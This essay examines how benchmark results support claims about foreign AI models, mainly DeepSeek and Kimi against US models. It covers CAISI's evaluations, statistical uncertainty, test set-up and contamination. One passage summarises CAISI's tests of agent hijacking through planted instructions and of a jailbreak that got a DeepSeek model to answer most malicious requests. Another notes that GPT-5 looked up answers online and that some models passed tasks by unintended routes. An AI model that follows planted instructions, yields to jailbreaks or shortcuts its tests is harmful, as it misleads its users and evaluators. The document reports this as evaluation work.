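# What benchmark results can show about the capability of foreign AI models

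## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish about a foreign model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and governments use them to judge how capable foreign models are. A foreign model is one developed outside a government's own country, and the government usually has to test it without the developer's help. In 2025 and 2026, most of these assessments concerned Chinese models, and benchmark scores made up most of the evidence.

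In spring 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, V4 Pro, with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose tables put the model about level with US models that were two months old. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months old. Both sets of scores can be accurate, without anyone having cheated, because it takes a good deal of reasoning to get from a score to a statement about what a model can do, and that reasoning can go wrong in several places.

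### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025 with much the same job, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISSI's listed tasks include evaluating US and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, as well as working for US dominance of international standards. Because the agency has a stake in the outcome, it is important that CAISI chose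 its benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year and describes tests of leading models before their public release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps, can do. It takes no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that runs independent evaluations, reviews other people's benchmarks and builds its own, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to its *Making sense of AI*.

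These organisations have ties to one another. AISI helps fund METR and uses METR's method for measuring the length of tasks, and Epoch AI has worked for the department that AISI is part of. Their agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected organisations.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a foreign model scores 80 percent on a coding benchmark and an official wants to know whether it can do some particular thing. What the official has in mind is a capability level, a stated degree of ability. It may be a threshold ("can break into a small company's network unaided") or parity with a named reference model ("as good as GPT-5"). To get there from the 80 percent, four things have to be true:

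1. The score is real. The evaluator ran the model properly, on sound tasks, under the same conditions as the models beside it in the table.
2. The score reflects skill and not recall.
3. The skill extends to work outside the test.
4. The resulting ability reaches the capability level in question.

Getting a real score is hard because the result also depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. A language model only produces text, so an evaluator who wants it to repair a program wraps it in a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares scaffolds on a public coding benchmark. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40 percent over the strongest model in a minimal scaffold. The token budget also matters. It limits how much text a model may read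 and write during a task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

DeepSeek's own figures show how far such settings can move a score. The company tested V4 Pro on the problems of a student mathematics tournament from February 2026. The model solved 31.7 percent with extended reasoning switched off and room for about 8,000 tokens. It solved 95.2 percent of the same problems with maximum reasoning, room for 384,000 tokens and a prompt that asked for rigorous proofs. The difference came from elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, scaffold and budget, to bring out a model's best performance. A developer knows how to do this for its own model and has no great incentive to work as hard on a rival's. The developer also picks which benchmarks go into the table.

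A properly run test can still measure memory if the model's training data included the test questions, their answers or close variants. This is called contamination, and it can happen when a developer collects a web page containing a competition problem and its worked solution. The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, whose owner keeps the tasks unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. Some of these benchmarks are more secret than others. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, meaning that a limited number of third parties may have seen them. Outsiders also cannot check an unpublished benchmark for bad questions. They have to trust whoever wrote it, which a foreign government or developer may be reluctant to do.

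External validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on work outside the test. Many benchmarks consist of self-contained problems that each test one skill, such as finding one flaw in one program. Real work combines many such steps, and a model that does the individual steps well may still do poorly on the whole task. In biology, for example, by 2025 the best models beat PhD-level experts on AISI's open-ended questions by up to 60 percent. But models struggled when AISI asked them to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from beginning to end, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

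DeepSeek also acknowledges in its report that standardised benchmarks leave a gap between test results and what users experience, so it built a private test from its engineers' daily coding work. After filtering for quality, it kept 30 tasks. V4 Pro passed 67 percent of them and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 passed 70 percent, a difference of one task. Using realistic tasks is an advantage, but 30 are too few to show which of two close models is better.

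Evaluators have two main ways to test models on something closer to real work. One is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack on its own, for example by finding a way in, stealing a password and then moving to the next machine. The other is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a professional an hour. Both are still tests made up of tasks someone chose, but their weaknesses differ from those of a list of exam questions.

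In the remaining comparison, with the capability level, a high score can mislead because of saturation, which occurs when leading models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. In the tournament just mentioned, V4 Pro and the three US models in DeepSeek's table all scored between 94 and 98 percent. On Apex, a harder mathematics set in the same table, the same four ranged from 34.5 to 60.9 percent, with V4 Pro at 38.3, a spread that the tournament scores don't show.

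Low scores can also mislead. A model that completes a task without help or leaked answers can do that task, but one that fails may have been held back by a poor scaffold, a small budget or a badly written prompt. AISI acknowledges that its own results may generally underestimate the most that models can do. A benchmark is therefore better at establishing that a foreign model has an ability than that it lacks one. This is a problem for governments, which often want assurance that a foreign model cannot yet do something.

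### Parity, lag and threshold

People who argue about foreign models tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

A claim of parity, that a model performs as well as another named model, holds only for the tasks compared. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, DeepSeek claims to match or beat top closed models in several areas but admits a measurable gap to the best of them in cybersecurity. Whether there is parity therefore depends on what one wants the model for. The size of a gap also depends on how it is calculated. In October 2026 Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3 percent, as reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The figure came from a single leaderboard, LiveBench, where V4.1 Flash had 81.1 and Anthropic's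 best model 83.4. If those scores are read as marks out of 100, the DeepSeek model lost about 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's. Later that autumn Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited another index, on which the best US model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 percent. New US models had come out in between, but the 3 and 28 percent figures can't be read as a trend, because they come from different indexes and the makers of the second had just changed how they calculate it.

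Lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that performs equally well. Measuring it across many benchmarks requires a common scale. CAISI gets one from a version of item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that uses the record of which tasks each model solves to estimate model ability and task difficulty together. Exam boards use the same idea to compare pupils who sat papers of unequal difficulty.

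Published estimates of the lag in 2026 vary widely. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months, a more modest claim than the two-month lag CAISI read from DeepSeek's tables. In July, after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a lead that had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. By late autumn, Tom's Hardware was reporting a gap of six to seven months between one Chinese and one US model, based on Epoch AI's figures, and possibly nine months for Chinese models in general. Some of this variation reflects real changes in the gap, and some comes from measuring different things, because gaps between two particular models, between two countries, and between freely downloadable and closed models are separate quantities. CAISI counts only publicly released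 models, so its eight-month estimate excludes models that US companies keep in-house. An eight-month lag also represents a larger difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly than when they are improving slowly.

A claim that a model has crossed a threshold compares it with a fixed standard, so it is independent of the other two claims. A model can trail the leader by eight months and still be able to attack a network unaided, if the leader could already do so nine months ago. Two models can also be level and both fall short. A threshold claim needs a success rate. AISI found that the best models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5 percent of the time in late 2023 and over 40 percent by mid-2025. Whether 40 percent counts as "can do it" depends on the use. That rate is poor for an employee but may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

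### What is different about a foreign model

All of this applies to domestic models too, but evaluators can often ask a domestic developer for information. AISI gets leading models before release and says it has privileged access to how companies develop them. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, none of which is Chinese. CAISI's mandate provides for voluntary agreements with private developers. Evaluators usually can't start testing a foreign model until its public release, and the first published scores are the developer's own. Epoch AI says it began running its own tests partly because the field as a whole relied on developers' claims.

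The worst gap is in information about training data. An evaluator who suspects contamination has no reliable way to learn from the developer whether particular questions were in the training set. DeepSeek discloses that it trained V4 Pro on about 33 trillion tokens, but an evaluator cannot tell from that total whether a given exam was included. Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, for example when it does well on old questions and badly on new ones of the same kind.

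Many Chinese models are easier to evaluate because they are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run their parameters, the numbers that training produced. An evaluator with a copy can test the model on its own machines, so held-out questions never reach the developer. It can also try several scaffolds and budgets, and return a year later with a better test, knowing that nobody has altered the model. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro this way and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. The hardware is expensive because V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Almost none of this is possible with a closed foreign model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service.

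### What depends on the verdict

Export controls are the most obvious case. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to hold back Chinese developers, so every estimate of the gap is also used to judge the policy. Reporting on the 3 percent figure, The Business Times said that Chinese gains raised questions about the usefulness of the controls. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the nine-month figure, treated tighter controls as part of the reason China was slipping. An official could conclude that the policy had failed or that it was working, depending on which figure they saw. The government may abandon a measure that works if the small gap is an artefact of saturated or leaked tests, or keep one that doesn't if the large gap is an artefact of poor elicitation.

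Evaluations also inform procurement, a more routine decision. NIST announced an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, buys AI. Chow raises the broader question of whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States. An inflated score can lead agencies to buy a weak product or make a harmless one look like a threat, and a deflated score can lead buyers to reject a cheap model that would have served them well.

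Cyber defence depends on both capability thresholds and the lag between closed US models and open-weight ones. When a closed US model learns to find serious software flaws, its developer can at least limit who uses it. Once an open-weight model can do the same, nobody can recall it. Defenders therefore have roughly the length of the lag to repair their systems. If an evaluator overstates the lag, defenders will have less time than they planned for, and if the evaluator understates it, they will rush into emergency repairs that can also break things.

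The lag also affects whether anyone can slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any measured lead would satisfy Washington. Qian notes that people there talk of China catching up even though evaluations have consistently shown it months behind, and that nobody had a clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Qian may well be right about the politics, but the accuracy of the measured lead will matter a great deal if governments ever negotiate a slowdown on Amodei's terms. A country that slowed by eight months because it measured an eight-month lead, when the true lead was two months, would end up six months behind.

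## The first US government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models in 2025

DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025 because it performed well and cost little to train. In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI released its results for DeepSeek on 30 September. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covers three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

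The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. CAISI also tested the models' security against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

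Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. CAISI tested it that month using the same method and published the scores on 12 December, alongside scores for six of the earlier models. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also found that Kimi still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 at cybersecurity and software tasks that take many steps.

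### How large a gap has to be

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-5 scored 86.9 percent and Kimi 83.8 percent. This gap of about three percentage points is a difference of six questions, with GPT-5 answering 172 correctly and Kimi 166.

The six-question gap could easily be due to chance. If the 198 questions are a sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is √(0.869 × 0.131/198), or 2.40 percentage points, for GPT-5 and 2.62 points for Kimi. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2.40² + 2.62²), or 3.6 points. A gap needs to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, and this one is slightly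 smaller than its standard error. The results are compatible with anything from a four-point lead for Kimi to a ten-point lead for GPT-5.

The same calculation for the benchmarks whose length CAISI has published gives very different answers:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gap | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
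| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 58 | 91.8 | 93.1 | −1.3 | 4.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 30 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 498 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 15 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 40 | 73.5 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 10.4 |

Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to break into a program or examine its files to find a secret string. The gap between the models' scores on it is more than three times its standard error, and chance would produce one that large about once in 750 comparisons of equally able models. The 15-point gap on CVE-Bench, where a model must write a working attack on a known software flaw, is no better evidence of a difference in ability than the three-point gap on GPQA-Diamond, because CVE-Bench has so few tasks. The seven-point gap on SWE-bench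 Verified is better evidence than either, though that benchmark turned out to have defects.

The task counts given here may differ slightly from those in the Kimi runs, because they come from other documents. The counts for the two cyber benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified come from a review of earlier test records that CAISI published in November 2025, and those for the two mathematics sets come from a 2026 report. CAISI also ran the cyber tasks more times for some models than for others. GPT-5's score of 73.5 percent can't come from a single pass through 40 tasks, which would require solving 29.4 of them, but it would fit 147 successes in five passes.

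For Cybench, it is safer to calculate the standard error from the 40 tasks than from the 200 attempts in those five passes, though if anything this makes the error too large. Repetition averages out a model's inconsistency, because a model that solves a task on one attempt may fail on the next, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a paper on how test settings change reasoning scores, reports that averages over repeated samples on GPQA-Diamond moved by at most 0.7 points when the whole trial was rerun. Replacing its 198 questions with new ones would move the scores several times as much.

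The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent samples, although both models answered the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison, so the true uncertainty is usually smaller. This strengthens the conclusion for Cybench. For GPQA-Diamond, the effect depends on the questions where the models differed, because questions that both got right or both got wrong don't show which is better. If GPT-5 got every question right that Kimi did, plus six more, the split would be six to zero. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time. If Kimi got one question right that GPT-5 missed, the split would be seven to one and the figure would rise to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. CAISI did not publish results for each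 question, but Kimi very probably got at least one right that GPT-5 missed.

On the six benchmarks in the table, none of Kimi's leads over V3.1 is large enough on its own to rule out chance. But across all eight benchmarks that CAISI reported, Kimi was ahead on seven and tied on the eighth. If the two models were equally capable, one of them would lead on all seven untied benchmarks only about once in 64 tries. The full set of results therefore supports CAISI's description of a "modest improvement." CAISI later used item response theory (IRT) to pool results explicitly.

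### Why easy questions tell so little

The other two benchmarks test broad knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent and Kimi 89.3. The seven models' scores spanned 4.7 points, compared with 57 on Cybench. R1, the oldest DeepSeek model in the table, scored 87.5 on MMLU-Pro, two points higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss, but it solved 16.7 percent of the Cybench tasks while gpt-oss solved 49.5 percent. Based on MMLU-Pro alone, all seven models would seem about equally capable, with R1 slightly better than gpt-oss.

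A benchmark is saturated when every model answers most of its questions correctly, and more careful measurement doesn't fix that. A question that every model answers correctly raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't help distinguish them. If nine in ten questions are like that, a 200-question test compares the models on only 20 questions, and a few faulty questions among those 20 may determine the ranking.

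The easier the questions, the more of them a test needs to detect the same difference in skill. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given question are twice another's. If the weaker model solves 50 percent of the questions, the stronger one solves 67 percent, and about 70 questions are enough to produce a gap of two standard errors. If the weaker model solves 90 percent, the stronger one solves 94.7 percent, and the test needs about 250 questions. If the weaker model solves 98 percent, the test needs about 1,200. The mathematics sets have 58 and 30 questions, far too few to detect such a difference between models that get nine in ten right. Kimi's lead on SMT 2025 amounts to less than one question.

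A benchmark can go from useful to saturated within a year. The 2025 models scored between 58 and 92 percent on OTIS-AIME. In July 2026, CAISI tested five newer models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and all five scored at least 97 percent on the same benchmark. Four of those models scored between 21 and 57 percent on ExploitBench, a new cyber benchmark in the same report. By then, CAISI was using Cybench and CVE-Bench only as historical data.

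Near-equal scores on a saturated benchmark show that both models have at least a minimum level of capability. They are not evidence that the models are equally capable, although developers can present them that way. Kimi answers graduate-level science questions about as well as GPT-5 does, and an official who only needs a model for that task needs no further comparison.

### Test conditions

Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that one can calculate. The test set-up can change a score just as much, often in one side's favour. CAISI made three relevant choices about the set-up: it ran the Chinese models on its own machines, and it gave the models the same scaffold and the same budget.

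CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the companies' online services, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Running a model this way makes the evaluator responsible for every setting, and a wrong setting can lower the score. Compressing the model's parameters to save memory can also lower it. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users, and checked that it could still reproduce two of Z.ai's own scores.

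Self-hosting matters more for the security tests than for mathematics. A company's online service can add filters that a downloaded copy lacks, and CAISI warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on security. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI could test them only through online services. The gap between 94 and 8 percent on jailbreaks is a fair guide for a business that plans to run its own copy of DeepSeek, but it may overstate the difference for someone using DeepSeek's app.

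In its 2026 tests, CAISI used ReAct, a ready-made agent included in the testing software Inspect, as the common scaffold. Giving every model the same scaffold prevents one from winning because of better software around it. But a shared scaffold can suit one model more than another, since developers tune their models to particular tools and prompts. It also tends to lower every model's score. CAISI says that its results on SWE-bench Verified are lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. This partly defends DeepSeek, because its own figures look less inflated after allowing for the set-up. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the 2025 evaluation found developers' scores on this benchmark optimistic and attributed this partly to differences in agent set-up, tools and token budgets.

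The wording of a prompt can change a model's score by more than the gap between two models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower. GPT-5 and Kimi were 1.3 and 7.6 points apart on two of the same mathematics sets.

CAISI measures the budget in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as one, each new token it reads counts as 23 percent of one, and every token it reads, new or repeated, counts as a further 2 percent. The last term accounts for an agent rereading the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new tokens, and reads 5 million in total, including repeats. It has used 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about half the 2026 limit of 500,000 for a SWE-bench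 Verified task.

A limit of this kind treats models more evenly than a cap on the number of steps, which would favour a model that does a lot in each step. But it penalises long reasoning, because what a model writes counts four times as much as what it reads for the first time. The weights also match some companies' prices better than others', so the same budget in weighted tokens is worth different amounts in dollars for different models. At the 2026 prices that CAISI lists, new input to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost 17 percent as much as output and repeated input 1.7 percent, fairly close to the 25 and 2 percent in CAISI's count. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 50 and 0.4 percent.

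Any token limit can also hide ability. AISI explains that capping tokens keeps tests affordable and comparable, but assumes that a larger budget would make little difference. In AISI's later work, models solved about 8 percent of its cyber tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, and a few tasks needed 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. These figures count plain tokens, while CAISI's limits count weighted ones, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, Kimi's 40 percent and GPT-5's 73.5 percent on Cybench are best read as what each model achieved within one budget and one scaffold. The scores don't show which model would have gained more from a larger budget.

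Access to the open internet helped GPT-5 slightly. CAISI reviewed its logs and found three instances in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and none for the DeepSeek models. Counting three whole tasks as failures would lower GPT-5's score to 66 percent, still 26 points ahead of Kimi, so the conclusion stands. The review also found that some models, including Opus 4, had passed some CVE-Bench tasks without exploiting the intended flaw, which is another reason to put little weight on that benchmark.

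### "American AI dominates"

GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, the same as its lead over Kimi, and both GPT-5 and Opus 4 were better than V3.1 at repairing software. On knowledge and mathematics, the American models' leads were small or uncertain. These scores support a narrower claim than the one made by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

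The term "American AI" is also too broad for what CAISI found. V3.1 outscored gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group, on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December table. Its 12-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is nearly four times the standard error of the difference. V3.1 also scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA-Diamond and both mathematics benchmarks, though each of those leads could be due to chance. Daily Security Review likewise attributes the American lead largely to one proprietary model.

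The "best U.S. model" in the press release appears to differ by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 22 percent more tasks than V3.1, while GPT-5 solved only 15 percent more. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 84 percent more, while Opus 4 solved only 17 percent more. By these scores, the claim of over 20 percent holds on both benchmarks only if one picks the best American model separately for each. That may be reasonable for describing a country's frontier, but a buyer has to choose one model. The figure is also relative, and the 22 percent on SWE-bench Verified is a difference of 12 percentage points.

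CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI wrote in the report that including models in it did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that its measures had known methodological limitations. CAISI also called the findings preliminary. These disclaimers are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "dominates", and the press release did not include them.

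### Objections to the comparison

The cost finding is the easiest to dispute. The release says American models were cheaper to use than comparable DeepSeek ones, but it bases this on one model, which cost 35 percent less than V3.1 on average and performed at a similar level. Ticong identifies it as GPT-5-mini. The American lead in performance therefore came from GPT-5 and Opus 4, while the lead in cost came from a smaller model that had no part in the largest performance gaps. CAISI argues that a cost comparison only makes sense between models of similar ability, and according to Daily Security Review, the report explains the pairing and acknowledges its limits. This is a good defence of the method, but a single pair of models can't show that American models in general are cheaper. MeriTalk also misstated the figure by reporting that DeepSeek cost 35 percent more. If the American model cost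 35 percent less than V3.1, then V3.1 cost about 54 percent more.

The choice of models also affects the political findings. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. MeriTalk points out that CAISI left out Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which others had found to generate misinformation. The September evaluation covered no Chinese developer except DeepSeek, but the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) summarised it as showing that Chinese models in general lagged behind.

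That newspaper also drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm's blog, objected to the national security framing and complained that readers could not tell how well the benchmarks represented real work, or in which language CAISI had tested for political bias. CAISI tested in both English and Chinese. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading party narratives 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The complaint about real work is harder to answer, because none of the scores in CAISI's tables measures performance outside a test.

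An evaluator with a political interest can bias a report without falsifying anything, by choosing which benchmarks to run, which models to compare and which result to put in the headline. The DeepSeek release shows signs of bias in its choice of models and headline, but the scores themselves show much less sign of it. CAISI has published findings favourable to Chinese models, which an office that simply produced the results its minister wanted would not have done. One CAISI table showed Kimi scoring slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks, and CAISI described Kimi's release as evidence of growing depth in China's AI sector. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after setting out rules for choosing that model.

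Outsiders can also check some of the results. The weights of V3.1 and Kimi are public, as are Cybench, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat those tests and see whether they find the same gaps. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks, so outsiders have to rely on the agency's reported results for those.

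## Leaked test questions and the AIME mathematics comparison

Anyone can check a score on a public benchmark, but they can also train a model on its questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of a new test soon appear in code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A developer can therefore contaminate a model without knowing it.

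### How questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test questions to leak is for the training data to include exact copies of them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported the model's score. The team has since fixed the error.

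Paraphrases are harder to spot. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. They searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1 percent sample of the much larger first stage. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the CodeForces programming-contest problems they checked. Translation can also disguise a question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines this problem in Arabic text. An English exam question could enter a Chinese model's training data in Chinese, and a search for the English words would miss it.

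To make synthetic training data, developers often have a model rewrite existing problems in many versions, so one leaked question can turn into dozens of these near-copies. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. If the questions put to the stronger model include test items, its worked solutions go into the training data even though the developer never collected an answer key. Distillation can also pass on real skill, so it isn't contamination in itself. Distillation is one possible explanation for the scores of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model.

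To measure the effect of this exposure, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three small models, Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, on 10,000 examples each. In one version of the training data, they replaced 500 examples with rewritten questions from half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Each of the 125 questions in that half had four rewritten versions, close to the team's estimate of the rate at which duplicates of a question occur in ordinary training data. On the other half of MuSR, whose questions had no duplicates in the added data, the exposed models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on the clean examples.

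The exposed models had become better at MuSR questions in general, but it is doubtful that they had become better at reasoning. In separate runs, training on duplicates raised Olmo 3's MuSR score by about 20 points but did not change its score on a related set of detective puzzles. However, Olmo 3 did barely better than guessing on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

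### Scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams

Outsiders who cannot see a model's training data have to judge from its behaviour whether it trained on the test questions. A lower score on a new exam than on an equally hard older one is a possible sign of this contamination, because the model cannot have trained on an exam that had not been written yet.

Gavin Leech, a researcher who also worked on the Olmo study, made this comparison in late 2025 with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils. Each year it has two new exams of 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes marking easy. The 2025 exams took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents that uses the AIME as a test. Leech checked that the two years were about equally hard for people, who did 4 percent better in 2025.

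He took the models' scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmark tests. Three of the 19 entries show the range:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 89.3 | 76.0 | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 84.0 | 82.0 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 88.7 | 87.7 | 1.1% |

The seven Chinese entries lost 21 percent of their score on average, and the twelve Western ones lost 10.4 percent. Leech gives a p-value of 0.09, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 9 percent of the time if the two groups didn't differ. The gap is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

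### How well the comparison holds up

Leech repeated the analysis with scores from two other groups, and the gap mostly disappeared. In figures from GAIR, a research group in Shanghai, Chinese models lost 19.4 percent and Western models 15.6 percent. In figures from Vals, an evaluation company, the losses were 11.2 and 10.8 percent. Leech gives these results little weight because both groups tested many weak models, whose scores are noisy. That concern is reasonable, but his main table also includes weak models, and a single one can easily move an average. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 15 to 6 percent, a drop of fewer than three questions that counts as a 60 percent loss. Without it, the average Western loss would be 5.9 percent and the gap would be wider. Leech also reran the comparison with only the top models and found a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 11, so weak models don't explain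 the gap in the main table.

Thirty questions are very few, even for strong models. By the calculation used earlier for CAISI's benchmarks, MiniMax-M1's fall from 84.7 to 61.0 percent is the only drop among the Chinese entries that exceeds twice its standard error. Pooling the models helps less than it seems to, because the seven entries come from only four companies. Three are DeepSeek models, and two are versions of Kimi K2 with almost the same 2024 score. If related models share training data and methods, they provide less evidence than unrelated ones would.

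Scores also depend on the test set-up. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, ran many of the same models on the 2025 exam. R1-0528 scored 89.2 percent in their test, compared with 76.0 in Leech's table, and DeepSeek's V3-0324 scored 50.0 instead of 41.0. At least one Western model, OpenAI's o1, also scored about ten points higher in MathArena's test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's two results were within a point of each other. R1-0528 would show almost no fall if its MathArena score for 2025 were compared with its Artificial Analysis score for 2024, though mixing set-ups like this is not a valid way to measure a fall. But R1-0528's two scores on the same 2025 exam differ by 13 points, which is as large as the fall that contamination is supposed to explain.

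The argument from dates also has a problem, because only three of the 19 models came out before the 2025 exam. DeepSeek-V3 lost 34 percent, GPT-4o 60 percent and o1 4 percent, which is not a useful basis for comparing countries. Most of the other models could have been trained on the 2025 questions, so a small loss may mean that a model was trained on both exams. Leech acknowledges that a strict test would exclude models that finished training after 12 February 2025, but thinks the result is clear enough without this step.

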